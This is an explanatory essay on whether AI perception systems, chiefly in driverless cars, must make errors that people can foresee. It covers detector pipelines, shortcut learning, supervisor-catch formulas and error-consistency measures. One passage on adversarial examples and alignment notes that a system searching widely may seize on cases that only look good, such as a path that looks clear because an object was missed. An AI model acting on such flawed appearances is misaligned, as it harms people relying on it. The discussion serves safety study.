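# Must AI that works around people make perceptual mistakes that people can predict?

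## How machine perception goes wrong, and what it means to foresee it

A perception system is the part of an AI system that turns sensor data into a description of what is present, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". Driverless cars, warehouse robots and the software that marks suspicious patches on X-rays all have one. Most perception systems now use neural networks, which learn from example images instead of following rules written by an engineer. These systems are often very accurate, but they sometimes fail on scenes that any person would read correctly, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some hold that a machine is safe around people only if its mistakes are ones people would expect. Others answer that a machine can hurt fewer people than a human would and still fail in ways that look bizarre. Judging between these views requires knowing where in the machine a mistake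 arises and what a person would need in order to expect it.

### From a camera image to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. In a car approaching a stopped vehicle, the camera delivers a frame, which is a grid of colour values, perhaps ten times a second. An object detector turns each frame into a list of boxes, each with a class label ("car", "cyclist") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system discards any box whose score falls below a threshold. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, so that the car in successive images counts as a single object with a position and a speed. A prediction module forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds, a planner picks a path, and a controller turns the plan into pressure on the brakes.

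Whether a detector reports an object depends heavily on the score threshold the object has to pass. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used a Tesla's front camera to film a white Honda Civic for thirty seconds, with blue and red emergency lights on the Honda switched off for the first half and flashing for the second. A person watching the film sees a car throughout, but the scores from four widely used detectors changed with the lights. With the lights off, the scores for "car" stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, they fluctuated, falling below 0.4 in three of the detectors, and in one pair of frames the score fell from 0.98 to 0.03. The researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector, so the result does not settle what Tesla's cars do.

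One missed frame seldom matters, because the tracker keeps following an object for a while without fresh detections. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked out how many misses it takes to cause a crash in one particular system. The car drove at up to 40 km/h and processed ten frames a second. After nine missed frames in a row, its tracker dropped the stopped vehicle ahead and the car no longer braked for it. In the worst case, a 0.48-second interruption in braking, or five frames, made the collision unavoidable, so a hazard takes at least fourteen misses. Their detector used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same count to a detector that draws two-dimensional boxes. Salay and colleagues count only hazardous misses, because a miss far down the road may have no consequence.

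When the detector misses an object, every later stage of the system plans as if it weren't there. The effects can continue after the object is detected again. In the simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked late, and 27.3 percent of the highway runs ended in a collision.

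A false alarm enters at the same place, as a box where there is no object. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats these "ghost" objects as a comfort issue rather than a safety issue, since they mostly cause needless braking. But that braking might endanger a driver close behind. Engineers cannot simply lower the threshold until the system misses nothing, because each reduction produces more ghosts.

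When a system locates an object correctly but mislabels it, the harm comes later, when the planner applies the wrong rules to the object. In *AI's vision problem*, the vision researcher Arryn Robbins imagines a vandalised stop sign that a car's software classifies as a billboard. The software detects the sign at the right distance, but a billboard doesn't require the car to stop.

A car can also perceive correctly and decide badly. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The perception system may correctly report that the lanes around it are clear, but driving past may still be a mistake, and the car should perhaps turn round. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which take in both images and text, similarly perceive the evidence but fail to act on it.

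Newer designs make this distinction less clear. Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that in 2024 Tesla replaced its whole chain with a single network that runs from camera input to steering and braking. Such a network need not produce a list of objects that someone could check. Many "end-to-end" systems do keep some such description internally, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo's model outputs objects and their attributes, partly so that the company can validate the car's behaviour while it drives. Without such a list, an onlooker can tell that the car did the wrong thing but not whether it misperceived the scene.

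### Why learned vision fails where people do not

Training rewards a network for right answers on the training images, and usually many different rules would give those answers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a shortcut if it works on familiar data but fails when conditions change. In their smallest demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape. People typically go by shape here, but nothing in the training images favoured shape over position.

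The same thing happens with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a network that labels a cat as an elephant because the cat is shown with an elephant's skin. One pneumonia detector did well at the hospitals that had supplied its training scans and surprisingly badly elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals. People also use context, and respond faster to objects in their usual surroundings, but their recognition suffers much less when the context is missing.

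Larger models still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about real images and found that even the best ones often relied on coincidences of this kind. Extra training on synthetic examples helped with coincidences that were new to the models, but somewhat reduced overall performance. *SPELUNKA* (2026) still describes such models as prone to relying on these coincidences.

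Shortcuts tend to show up when a model receives an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike its training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that is shown a picture of a fish. Anyone could foresee that failure, but CSET adds that people cannot always intuit which inputs will look different to a model. Rotated objects are one example. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) turned computer models of 51 kinds of object to odd angles and asked people and machines to choose between two names for each. People with unlimited time got 98.9 percent of the rotated objects right. The best of five pure vision networks got 70.1 percent, where guessing would give 50. The researchers had picked about half of the rotated images because another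 network failed on them, which biases the test against machines. On the other half, the best network still got only 82 percent right, while people were nearly perfect.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, scored 97.7 percent on the same rotated objects. So only some vision systems in 2024 had trouble recognizing objects at odd angles, and anyone who had learned to expect that trouble would have been wrong about Gemini.

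An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads it. *People and AI See Things Differently* (Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman, 2018) gives the example of a sticker on a road sign, which a driver hardly notices but which may make a car's vision system miss the sign altogether. Such inputs may be rare on real roads, since somebody has to make them. But they show that the error boundary, the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong, can run very close to ordinary scenes.

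### Accurate, human-like, predictable, explained

People who ask for a vision system they can understand may want it to be right more often, to make the mistakes a person would make, to fail only when they expect it to, or to come with an explanation of its mistakes. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses a thought experiment to show that equally accurate systems can differ in how predictable they are. Six driving systems all score 62.5 percent over journeys that vary in how foggy and how winding they are. System A does worse as the road gets more winding, and system B as the fog thickens, so a passenger who knows this can decline the bad trips. The failures of two more systems can be predicted only by considering fog and bends together. The failures of the last two follow no evident pattern. The paper argues that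 predictability should take priority over performance. This is a strong claim, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, and the paper addresses that case by calling for a balance of the two.

A machine can be as accurate as people and still make different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues also showed people their rotated objects for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, and people's scores dropped towards those of the networks, but the people and the networks got different images wrong. Mistakes can also be more or less humanlike. One can imagine a person mistaking a hairless cat for a tiger, but not for an elephant. Robbins remarks that a system that relied more on shape might still make the first mistake but would be unlikely to make the second.

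Fog shows how an error can be predictable without being human-like. In a test chamber with visibility of 30 to 40 metres, *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that a standard camera picked up only strongly reflecting objects, such as a construction sign. A driver who knows that the car relies on ordinary cameras can see the fog and expect trouble. But the camera does not fail as an eye does. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that car cameras often have simple lenses without anti-glare coatings, and that the networks processing their images were trained on images taken in normal conditions. A driver in fog also usually knows that he cannot see. The American road-safety regulator, in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raised the concern that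 Tesla's camera-only system often does not recognise poor visibility in time. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system had failed to detect the poor conditions or had warned the driver only just before impact.

The prediction changes again if the car has radar, which works through fog and dust that obscure cameras, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Someone who judges the conditions by eye, without knowing which sensors the car has, will then expect failures that do not happen.

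Amershi and colleagues describe an error even less like one a person would make. Many semi-autonomous cars of the time focused on moving objects and ignored stationary ones, and some drove into stopped vehicles. An attentive driver would not overlook a fire engine parked across the lane. But a driver who knew that the car ignored stationary objects could have predicted the failure and taken the wheel.

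People can also fail to foresee errors that are human-like. Suppose a car's cameras miss a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, and the person in the driver's seat would have missed the pedestrian too. Because the error is human-like, the driver gets no warning of it. They may know that night driving is risky in general, but they cannot foresee this failure or notice that the pedestrian is missing from the car's display.

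An error that people can't predict may still be detectable, meaning that they recognise it once they see both the scene and the system's output. Some cars show the driver which objects they have detected, so the driver can notice that a lorry is missing from the screen even if nobody expected the error. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that checking an output is easier than forecasting one. But checking takes time. A radiologist can go back to the scan, while somebody taking over a moving car may have a second or less.

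Explaining a mistake comes later still. Once investigators had found the metal token, they could explain why the pneumonia detector did badly at new hospitals, but a doctor at one of those hospitals could not have known this beforehand. An explanation can help someone predict similar mistakes if it reaches the person who needs it.

### Who has to foresee the failure

That person may be a supervisor, who watches the system and steps in when it fails. In the driver-assistance products that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the car can do all of the driving while the driver monitors it and stays ready to take control. The driver has to foresee particular failures seconds ahead, using a display and perhaps months of practice. A bystander, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, has neither. Detectable errors don't help bystanders who never see the system's output, and most of them will assume that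 the car has noticed them if a human driver would have.

Safety engineers have test data and time, and they rarely need to know which particular frame a system will get wrong. Salay and colleagues, for instance, separate crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) from the rest and estimate the rate of missed detections in each group. An engineer can call a system predictable on that basis even if its mistakes still surprise the people who encounter it on the street.

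*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this dependence on the forecaster into its definition. In simplified form, the unpredictability Q of a system is

Q = min E[S(p, v)]

where v is what actually happens, p is a forecast of it, S is a penalty for bad forecasts, E is the average over cases, and the minimum runs over the forecasters one chooses to allow. If one allows only forecasters with little information, Q goes up, although the system is the same.

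The formula also separates knowing an error rate from foreseeing an error. Suppose a system reads 70 percent of scenes correctly, and the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Someone who knows only the overall rate can do no better than forecast 0.7 every time, for an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and cannot pick out which scenes the system will misread. Someone who also knows that the system fails whenever there is fog, and only then, has a penalty of zero. The rate may be enough to decide whether to put a system on the road, but a driver cannot work out from it when to take the wheel.

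People pick up that second sort of knowledge mostly by practice. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a user's mental model, a working picture of what a system can do and when it fails, as a function that marks each input true if the user trusts the system to get it right and false if not. Users build this model over many encounters. Someone new to the system can reason only from their own eyesight, so CSET's warning applies to them in full. After some months, the same person may know that the car brakes for shadows under one particular bridge, and so expect the error even though it is as strange as before.

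What a supervisor has learned about a system's mistakes may be out of date after a software update. Amershi and colleagues point out that a retrained model can make fewer mistakes overall but begin to fail in situations it used to handle, so the supervisor keeps watching for the old failures and misses the new ones. A pedestrian who meets an automated car only once has to guess, without practice, what mistakes it will make.

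## The argument that safe perception must fail as people expect

Someone who has to guess a machine's mistakes without practice will probably start from the mistakes people make. The argument for human-like perception builds on this. Every perception system makes errors, so safety depends partly on people catching those errors or avoiding their effects. People do this by anticipating when mistakes are likely, which they have learned from a lifetime among other people. Machine vision makes mistakes in different situations. The conclusion is that a machine is safe around people only if it makes mistakes in situations where people would expect them.

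Slate (2016) applied an early version of this argument to driverless cars. It conceded that errors are not so bad if cars make fewer than people do, but warned that these would be "errors a human would never make", such as mistaking a cloud for a truck. It is not obvious why an error's strangeness should matter once errors are rare, and later versions of the argument depend on the answer.

### The premises and their sources

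*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) suggests that trusting a model might mean feeling comfortable giving up control to it. In that case, it matters which cases the model gets right as well as how many. If the model errs where people also err, and is usually right where people are right, handing over control should not be expected to make results worse. If it errs on inputs that people get right, there may always be some advantage in keeping a human supervisor.

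Suppose a person misreads 100 scenes in 10,000. System A misreads 80 of those same scenes and no others. Putting A in charge prevents 20 mistakes, and a supervisor adds nothing, because he would misread the same 80 scenes. System B misreads only 30 scenes, all of which the person would have read correctly. Without a supervisor, B is much safer than A, but a supervisor could still improve on B by catching its mistakes, possibly bringing them down to zero. Lipton's condition identifies when a supervisor has nothing left to contribute, but it doesn't establish which system is safer, and Lipton doesn't claim that it does.

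A supervisor who could catch a mistake may still not be looking for it. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that society has spent millennia building safeguards against the kinds of mistakes people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they repeat a task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on and count the instruments afterwards. These measures work because people tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, make more of them when tired, and often admit what they don't know, as someone who can't do calculus usually will.

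Schneier and Sanders say that AI mistakes come at seemingly random times and with full confidence. A language model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. They see two possible remedies, either building models that make more human-like mistakes or inventing safeguards that suit the mistakes AI makes. One such safeguard is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a person would not tolerate. The second remedy counts against the conclusion that safe systems *must* err as people do. For example, a car's tracker keeps track of an object that goes undetected for a few frames, which already protects against a kind of lapse that human drivers don't have.

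Schneier and Sanders write mainly about language models, and their description fits vision less well because fog and parked vehicles produce clusters of perception errors. In the lecture slides *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, Baeza-Yates (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that human errors are noisy while AI errors are "systematic by design".

The same system's errors can be described as systematic or as random. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, treats a trained model as a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input. Its mistakes therefore follow some rule. But the rule may depend on a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, and the mistakes will look random to a doctor who doesn't know about the token. The disagreement matters because a supervisor can learn to predict systematic errors with enough practice, but not random ones.

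The argument rests on the premise that machines make different mistakes from people. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) credit the concept of a non-human error to *The Relevance of Non-Human Errors in Machine Learning*, a 2022 workshop paper by Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar. For example, a network may confidently call a dog a cat, while a person may confuse a Siberian husky with a malamute. Baeza-Yates also calls non-human errors "unknown failure modes".

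How common non-human errors are depends heavily on the test and the definition. Baeza-Yates reports that a model sorting pet photographs into 37 breeds made 241 errors in 2022, of which only 8 were non-human. In the 2026 paper, a model classified 18,500 pet pictures from the web and made 4,280 errors, of which 1,843, or 43 percent, confused cats with dogs. On skin lesions the share was 70 percent, 220 errors out of 314, but there the researchers counted any confusion of benign with malignant as non-human, though they acknowledge that people make some of these mistakes too. Their label therefore reflected how much harm an error could do, even if the error was not a strange one.

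Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also assert that non-human errors cause most deaths in automated driving. They support this with two examples rather than a count: a Tesla that did not recognise a white truck against a cloudy sky, and an Uber car that did not recognise a woman crossing at night with a bicycle. Calling the second crash a non-human error assumes that an attentive driver would have seen the woman in time, which is a question about human eyesight.

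Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that even models that were more accurate than people overall differed from them significantly and consistently in where they made mistakes.

The argument also depends on people *expecting* human-like errors, and there is less evidence for this. *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks* (2021) hypothesizes that users will expect image classifiers to succeed and fail as people do. The experiment altered pictures of tools in 17 ways and compared how well people and six classifiers named them. None of the changes greatly impaired human recognition. This shows what people can see, but measuring what they think a machine can see would take a different kind of experiment.

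### Adversarial examples and the alignment problem

Some researchers extend the argument beyond cameras. They regard adversarial examples as a small version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually value. People recognise a tortoise easily but can't write down how they do it, so engineers train networks on labelled pictures instead. The trained network agrees with people about almost every ordinary picture. But adversarial examples lie very close to those pictures, and an attacker can find them by searching, though nobody would find one by chance. Values are also easier to apply than to write down. A system that had learned them from examples might agree with people in every test and still depart from them in cases the tests almost never reach.

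*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why this could matter even without an attacker. Even if a system correctly judges whether an action looks good in virtually all ordinary cases, it is not safe for guiding an enormous search over possible actions, because the search may turn up the strange cases it gets wrong. A car's planner runs a small search of this kind when it compares paths. If it favors the path that looks clearest, it may choose one that looks clear only because the perception system missed something on it.

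The essay also describes a more hopeful study by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained image classifiers to withstand small alterations, then looked for larger ones that would still fool them. The alterations they found, less than a quarter the size of the typical difference between two photographs, changed people's answers as well as the models'. So at least some of the gap between machine and human vision may come from how engineers train the models.

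The analogy proves less than it seems to for ordinary roads, because a car mostly meets scenes that nobody has picked to be the worst possible. People also agree much more about what a picture shows than about what is good. Almost everyone agrees on whether a picture shows a tortoise, which gives engineers something to correct the network against.

### What a supervisor catches

Whether strange mistakes are worse than familiar ones depends on what the supervisor does about them. He has to be checking the system's output when the error happens, and he has to recognise that the output is wrong. If he always corrects the errors he recognises, and does so in time, then

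errors left = errors × (1 − P(supervisor checks | error) × P(supervisor recognises it | checked))

The first probability is the chance that the supervisor is checking, given that an error has occurred. It goes up when errors are predictable. The second is the chance that he recognises the error once he checks, and it goes up when errors are detectable.

In an invented example, two systems each make 1,000 errors. The first makes human-like errors in places where the supervisor expects trouble, so he checks 90 percent of them. But he tends to be fooled by the same scenes as the system, and he recognises only 30 percent of the errors he checks. He catches 27 percent of the total (0.9 × 0.3), and 730 errors remain. The second system makes non-human errors, and he would recognise 95 percent of those he checked. But they occur where he isn't looking, so he checks only 5 percent of them, and about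 952 remain.

| Errors of the system | Checked | Recognised if checked | Left out of 1,000 | Left if every output is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 90% | 30% | 730 | 700 |
| Non-human, unexpected | 5% | 95% | about 952 | 50 |
| Non-human, expected | 90% | 95% | 145 | 50 |

The human-like system does better when the supervisor checks only where he expects trouble. If he checks every output, it leaves fourteen times as many errors as the non-human system. Human-like errors are easier to foresee but harder to detect. With these figures, the non-human system does better once he checks more than about 28 percent of its errors.

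The bottom row of the table is a problem for the argument. It describes errors that look bizarre but that the supervisor has learned to expect, such as a car's habit of ignoring stationary vehicles. He checks at the right time and sees at once what is wrong, so only 145 errors get past him. If the aim is to help supervisors, the AI's errors should be ones that they can foresee and would not make themselves, rather than ones that resemble human errors.

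The number of errors can also matter more than their kind. Even with a supervisor who checks one in twenty, the system with unexpected non-human errors would leave fewer uncaught than the human-like system's 730 if it made fewer than about 766.

Lipton's point about supervision corresponds to the column in which the supervisor checks everything. Keeping the supervisor is very useful where the machine errs and people don't, because he could remove 950 errors out of 1,000. Where people err too, he could remove only 300. But the advantage Lipton describes exists only if the supervisor is looking, and people often can't look at everything. For example, a camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour.

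Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, call total overlap between human and machine errors the worst case. Lipton sees no disadvantage in handing over control in nearly the same situation. The two views are compatible because Lipton asks whether the machine can do without the person, while Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues ask what the two can achieve together. Someone who relies on a human supervisor should therefore hope for different errors, even though shared errors would make it easier to justify removing the supervisor.

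Real figures for the recognition step are easiest to get where people check everything. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) had 801 untrained reviewers judge twelve pairs of faces each. Nine of the pairs showed different people whom a commercial face-recognition algorithm would have matched, at security settings ranging from one false match in 1,000 comparisons to one in 100,000. The reviewers did not know what the algorithm had decided. They caught some false matches, but fewer at the stricter settings.

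A stricter setting removes the crude false matches and keeps those that the algorithm scores as most alike, which apparently look more alike to people too. So an operator who tightens a system to reduce its errors may leave the reviewer with errors harder to see. The reviewers' performance also depended on which of the four algorithms produced the pairs, although all four were about equally accurate. A buyer who compares only accuracy figures would miss that difference.

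Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found something similar with two other face-recognition models. People corrected the mistakes of a single model more easily than mistakes the two models shared. On pairs the models had misjudged, the human judges agreed with one another no better than chance.

The share of errors that a supervisor checks is harder to estimate, partly because it changes with experience. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on teams of people and AI, concludes that trust in an AI teammate drops quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. A driver whose car has just failed to detect a parked fire engine will probably watch the car more closely for weeks, so the 5 percent in the example might change. A human-like error that the driver never recognises doesn't affect his trust. Bizarre errors may therefore do some good by making people more watchful, as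 long as the first one isn't fatal. But they may also do harm by driving people away from safe machines. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates cite research in which people reacted much more negatively to unnatural mistakes, and someone who gives up a safe machine after one absurd error may return to a more dangerous way of doing the job.

The formula leaves out the mistakes that supervisors introduce. Edakoth and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers made a team perform worse by overruling algorithms that were right. In the earlier example, a supervisor who checked all 10,000 of system B's scenes and trusted his own eyes each time would correct its 30 mistakes and introduce 100 of his own.

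### When nobody is watching

A fully driverless car has no supervisor in the driver's seat to catch its errors, so all 1,000 remain, whether they are human-like or not. The easiest way to reduce the harm is for the car to make fewer or less serious errors.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that automation has moved human error in road accidents from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, when people write the software. Such errors are latent, which makes them much harder to mitigate, and engineers have to find them by testing before the car goes on the road. Testing can miss human-like errors too. If the people who labelled the test images overlooked the same pedestrian as the car, the test will not count a mistake.

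Bystanders can still protect themselves, but only if they guess correctly what the machine has seen. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road knows that drivers may not see her, so she waits for a gap. If a self-driving car has the same weakness, her caution protects her from it too. At noon she steps onto a crossing in full view, because any driver would see her there. If the car misses people in conditions she wouldn't recognize as dangerous, she has no reason to wait. She has no display that would show her the error, however glaring it is, and by the time she notices that the car hasn't slowed down, it may be too late.

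Pedestrians are the best case for human-like errors, because a pedestrian has only her knowledge of people to predict what a self-driving car might miss. But her predictions protect her only when she can act on them. Someone who has to cross an unlit road every evening can't always wait until it's empty, even if she expects that a car may not detect her in the dark.

She can also judge the car by how it moves. According to Slate, drivers constantly read other people's intentions, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step out, and pedestrians do the same with cars. Lipton mentions a 2013 study by Anca Dragan and colleagues, *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, as an example of research on how people interpret a robot's actions. A car that starts braking early gives the pedestrian evidence that it will stop, whatever kind of mistakes its network makes. Sudden movements give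 no such warning. IEEE Spectrum's list of crashes due to faulty software includes a driverless Cruise taxi that stopped abruptly during a left turn in June 2022. Engineers can make motion easier to read without making perception more human, though early braking doesn't help a pedestrian the car hasn't detected.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

"Safe perception must be predictable" can mean that predictability is necessary for safety, that it is sufficient, or only that it helps.

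A system's perceptual mistakes do not always have to be predictable for it to be safe. A supervisor who checks every output catches all but 50 of the 1,000 strange errors without having foreseen any of them. A second sensor may catch an error that surprises everyone, and a system may err so rarely that it is safer than the alternative even if nobody catches its errors. The claim that predictability is necessary is much more plausible where only a person's expectations can keep an error from causing an injury, and where errors are common or severe enough to matter. A driver who supervises a car at speed and can't study its display all the time is close to that position, as is the pedestrian at the crossing.

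Predictability is not enough to make a system safe, since a system that always fails is predictable too. A correct forecast prevents harm only if someone can act on it, such as by slowing down or refusing the trip.

It is hard to deny that predictability helps, since more of the errors then occur when the supervisor is checking. But if engineers achieve it by making the machine's errors more human-like, the supervisor may recognise fewer of them, and in the example this drawback is large. Engineers can avoid it by teaching him the machine's peculiar weaknesses or by keeping the car off the road in fog.

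### Does anyone need to see inside the machine?

Many people hope to make machine errors predictable through interpretability, meaning an understanding of how a model arrives at its outputs. Shen argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. To trust a model, as he defines it, is to expect that it will do a specified job on a specified kind of data. He then ranks people by their access to the model:

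- At level 0, a person doesn't know that the model exists.
- At level 1, they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent.
- At level 2, they can run it on whatever they like without seeing inside.
- At level 3, they can also see how it works.

Someone at level 2 can test the model on the job in question and count how often it fails. That is enough to judge whether the model deserves trust, so level 3 is not necessary. For example, doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their own pulse at first and gradually stop.

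Seeing inside a system is not enough either. A programmer can trust a very short program after reading it, but tests anything longer by running it. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned of bugs in some code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Seeing inside can even make supervision worse. Shen cites an experiment in which people trusted transparent models too much and were less able to correct the models' mistakes. In terms of the formula, transparency had lowered the chance of recognising an error.

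Shen rejects the idea that people need to follow a machine's reasoning before they can predict its errors. This objection is compatible with Lipton's condition, which concerns the inputs on which a model errs and can be tested without looking inside the model. It is also compatible with predictability, because trust in Shen's sense is a prediction of behaviour.

The best reply is that level 2 access is least useful for the most dangerous errors, because testing requires examples of the situations that matter, and the worst perception errors often come in situations nobody thought to test. Shen concedes much of this. He grants that testing can take enormous effort in practice, and that looking inside the system needs less data, copes better with a vaguely specified job, and is especially good at exposing weaknesses. One network, for instance, recognised chocolate sauce by the spoons that often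 appeared beside it. Anyone who knows this can predict that the network will miss sauce without a spoon, even if the test set had no such picture.

Most of the people at risk also lack level 2 access. A driver can't test his car at a thousand foggy junctions, and a pedestrian may not even know that the approaching car drives itself. Shen wants developers to do the testing and give users the results, as pairs of evidence and conclusion that he calls behaviour certificates. That could work for a driver, who can read before setting off that the car tends to miss stationary vehicles, but a pedestrian will never read the certificate and has to rely on whoever tested the car and allowed it on her street. Shen treats this kind of trust between people as a separate and harder problem.

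## Measuring whether machines and people make the same mistakes

The number of mistakes a perception system makes does not show whether people would make the same ones. Suppose a person and a network each label 1,000 photographs and each get 900 right. Both are 90 percent accurate, whether they mislabeled the same 100 photographs or two entirely different sets of 100. To tell these cases apart, vision scientists compare the person's and the network's answers image by image.

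### Counting shared mistakes

The most widely used score is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how well two raters agree. It begins with c_obs, the share of images on which the two observers get the same result, either both right or both wrong. Two accurate observers will have a high c_obs even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). So the agreement to expect by chance is

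c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest amount there could have been:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same images, a κ of 0 means that they share as many errors as expected by chance, and a negative κ means that they share fewer.

Suppose the person and the network were both wrong on 30 of the 1,000 photographs. Then each was wrong alone on 70, so they differed on 140 and agreed on 860, which makes c_obs 0.86. By chance they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This gives κ = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. Two observers whose errors were unrelated would have shared about 10 errors instead of 30.

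Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give a more intuitive interpretation of κ in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest left to chance, to produce their level of agreement. In the example, the network agrees with the person as often as if it had copied 22 percent of the person's results. Copying would reproduce about 22 of the person's 100 errors, and chance would add about 8 more, for a total of 30.

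The formula corrects for accuracy, but κ still depends on it. If a person gets 90 percent of the images right and a network only 50 percent, κ can't exceed 0.2, even if the network fails on every image the person fails on. A machine that never made a mistake would have a κ of 0 with any person.

The score is also unstable on easy images. Two observers who are each 99 percent accurate make only 10 errors each in 1,000 images, and each additional error they share raises κ by about 0.1. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, with accuracy around 75 percent and no higher than 90 percent. People are much more accurate than that on clear photographs of everyday objects, so researchers usually distort the images until people make enough mistakes to compare.

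### The same wrong label

Error consistency doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls the same cat a frog, the two count as agreeing. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore use two more scores alongside error consistency.

Misclassification agreement covers only the images that both observers got wrong. It measures how often they chose the same wrong label, again corrected for chance:

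MA = (a_obs − a_exp) / (1 − a_exp)

Here a_obs is the share of joint errors with matching labels, and a_exp is the share that would match if each observer assigned its usual wrong labels at random. If the labels matched on 18 of the 30 joint errors, a_obs is 0.6. If each observer spread its wrong answers evenly over the same five labels, their labels would match by chance one time in five, so a_exp is 0.2 and MA is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. MA excludes images that only one observer got wrong, which in the example include the network's 70 errors on photographs that the person read correctly.

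Class-level error divergence compares types of confusion. For each true class, such as cat, it takes the share of an observer's errors that went to "dog", to "frog" and so on. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two such distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The score is a weighted sum over the classes:

CLED = Σ wᵢ × JSD(πᵢᴬ, πᵢᴮ)

where πᵢᴬ and πᵢᴮ are the two observers' error distributions for class i, and wᵢ is that class's share of all their errors. A low value means similar confusions. The observers need not have looked at the same images, so researchers can compare, say, people's mistakes on blurred pictures with their mistakes on noisy ones. But the score can't show whether individual errors coincide. A person and a network who each mistake ten cats for dogs, and make no other errors, have a divergence of 0 even if they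 were ten different cats.

### The first comparisons

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image and combine local details into larger patterns, layer by layer. The people and networks sorted the same images into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. The people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. The test included 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 pictures of one object with the surface texture of another. For these last pictures, the category that matched the object's shape counted as correct.

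On the pictures with borrowed textures, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, designed to resemble the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066, and AlexNet, from 2012, reached 0.080. The networks' mistakes were much more like one another's. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711, and the highest value for any pair of networks was 0.793, between two with quite different designs. Networks that did better on ordinary photographs made mistakes no more like people's on the textured pictures or the line drawings, although their mistakes were somewhat closer to people's on silhouettes.

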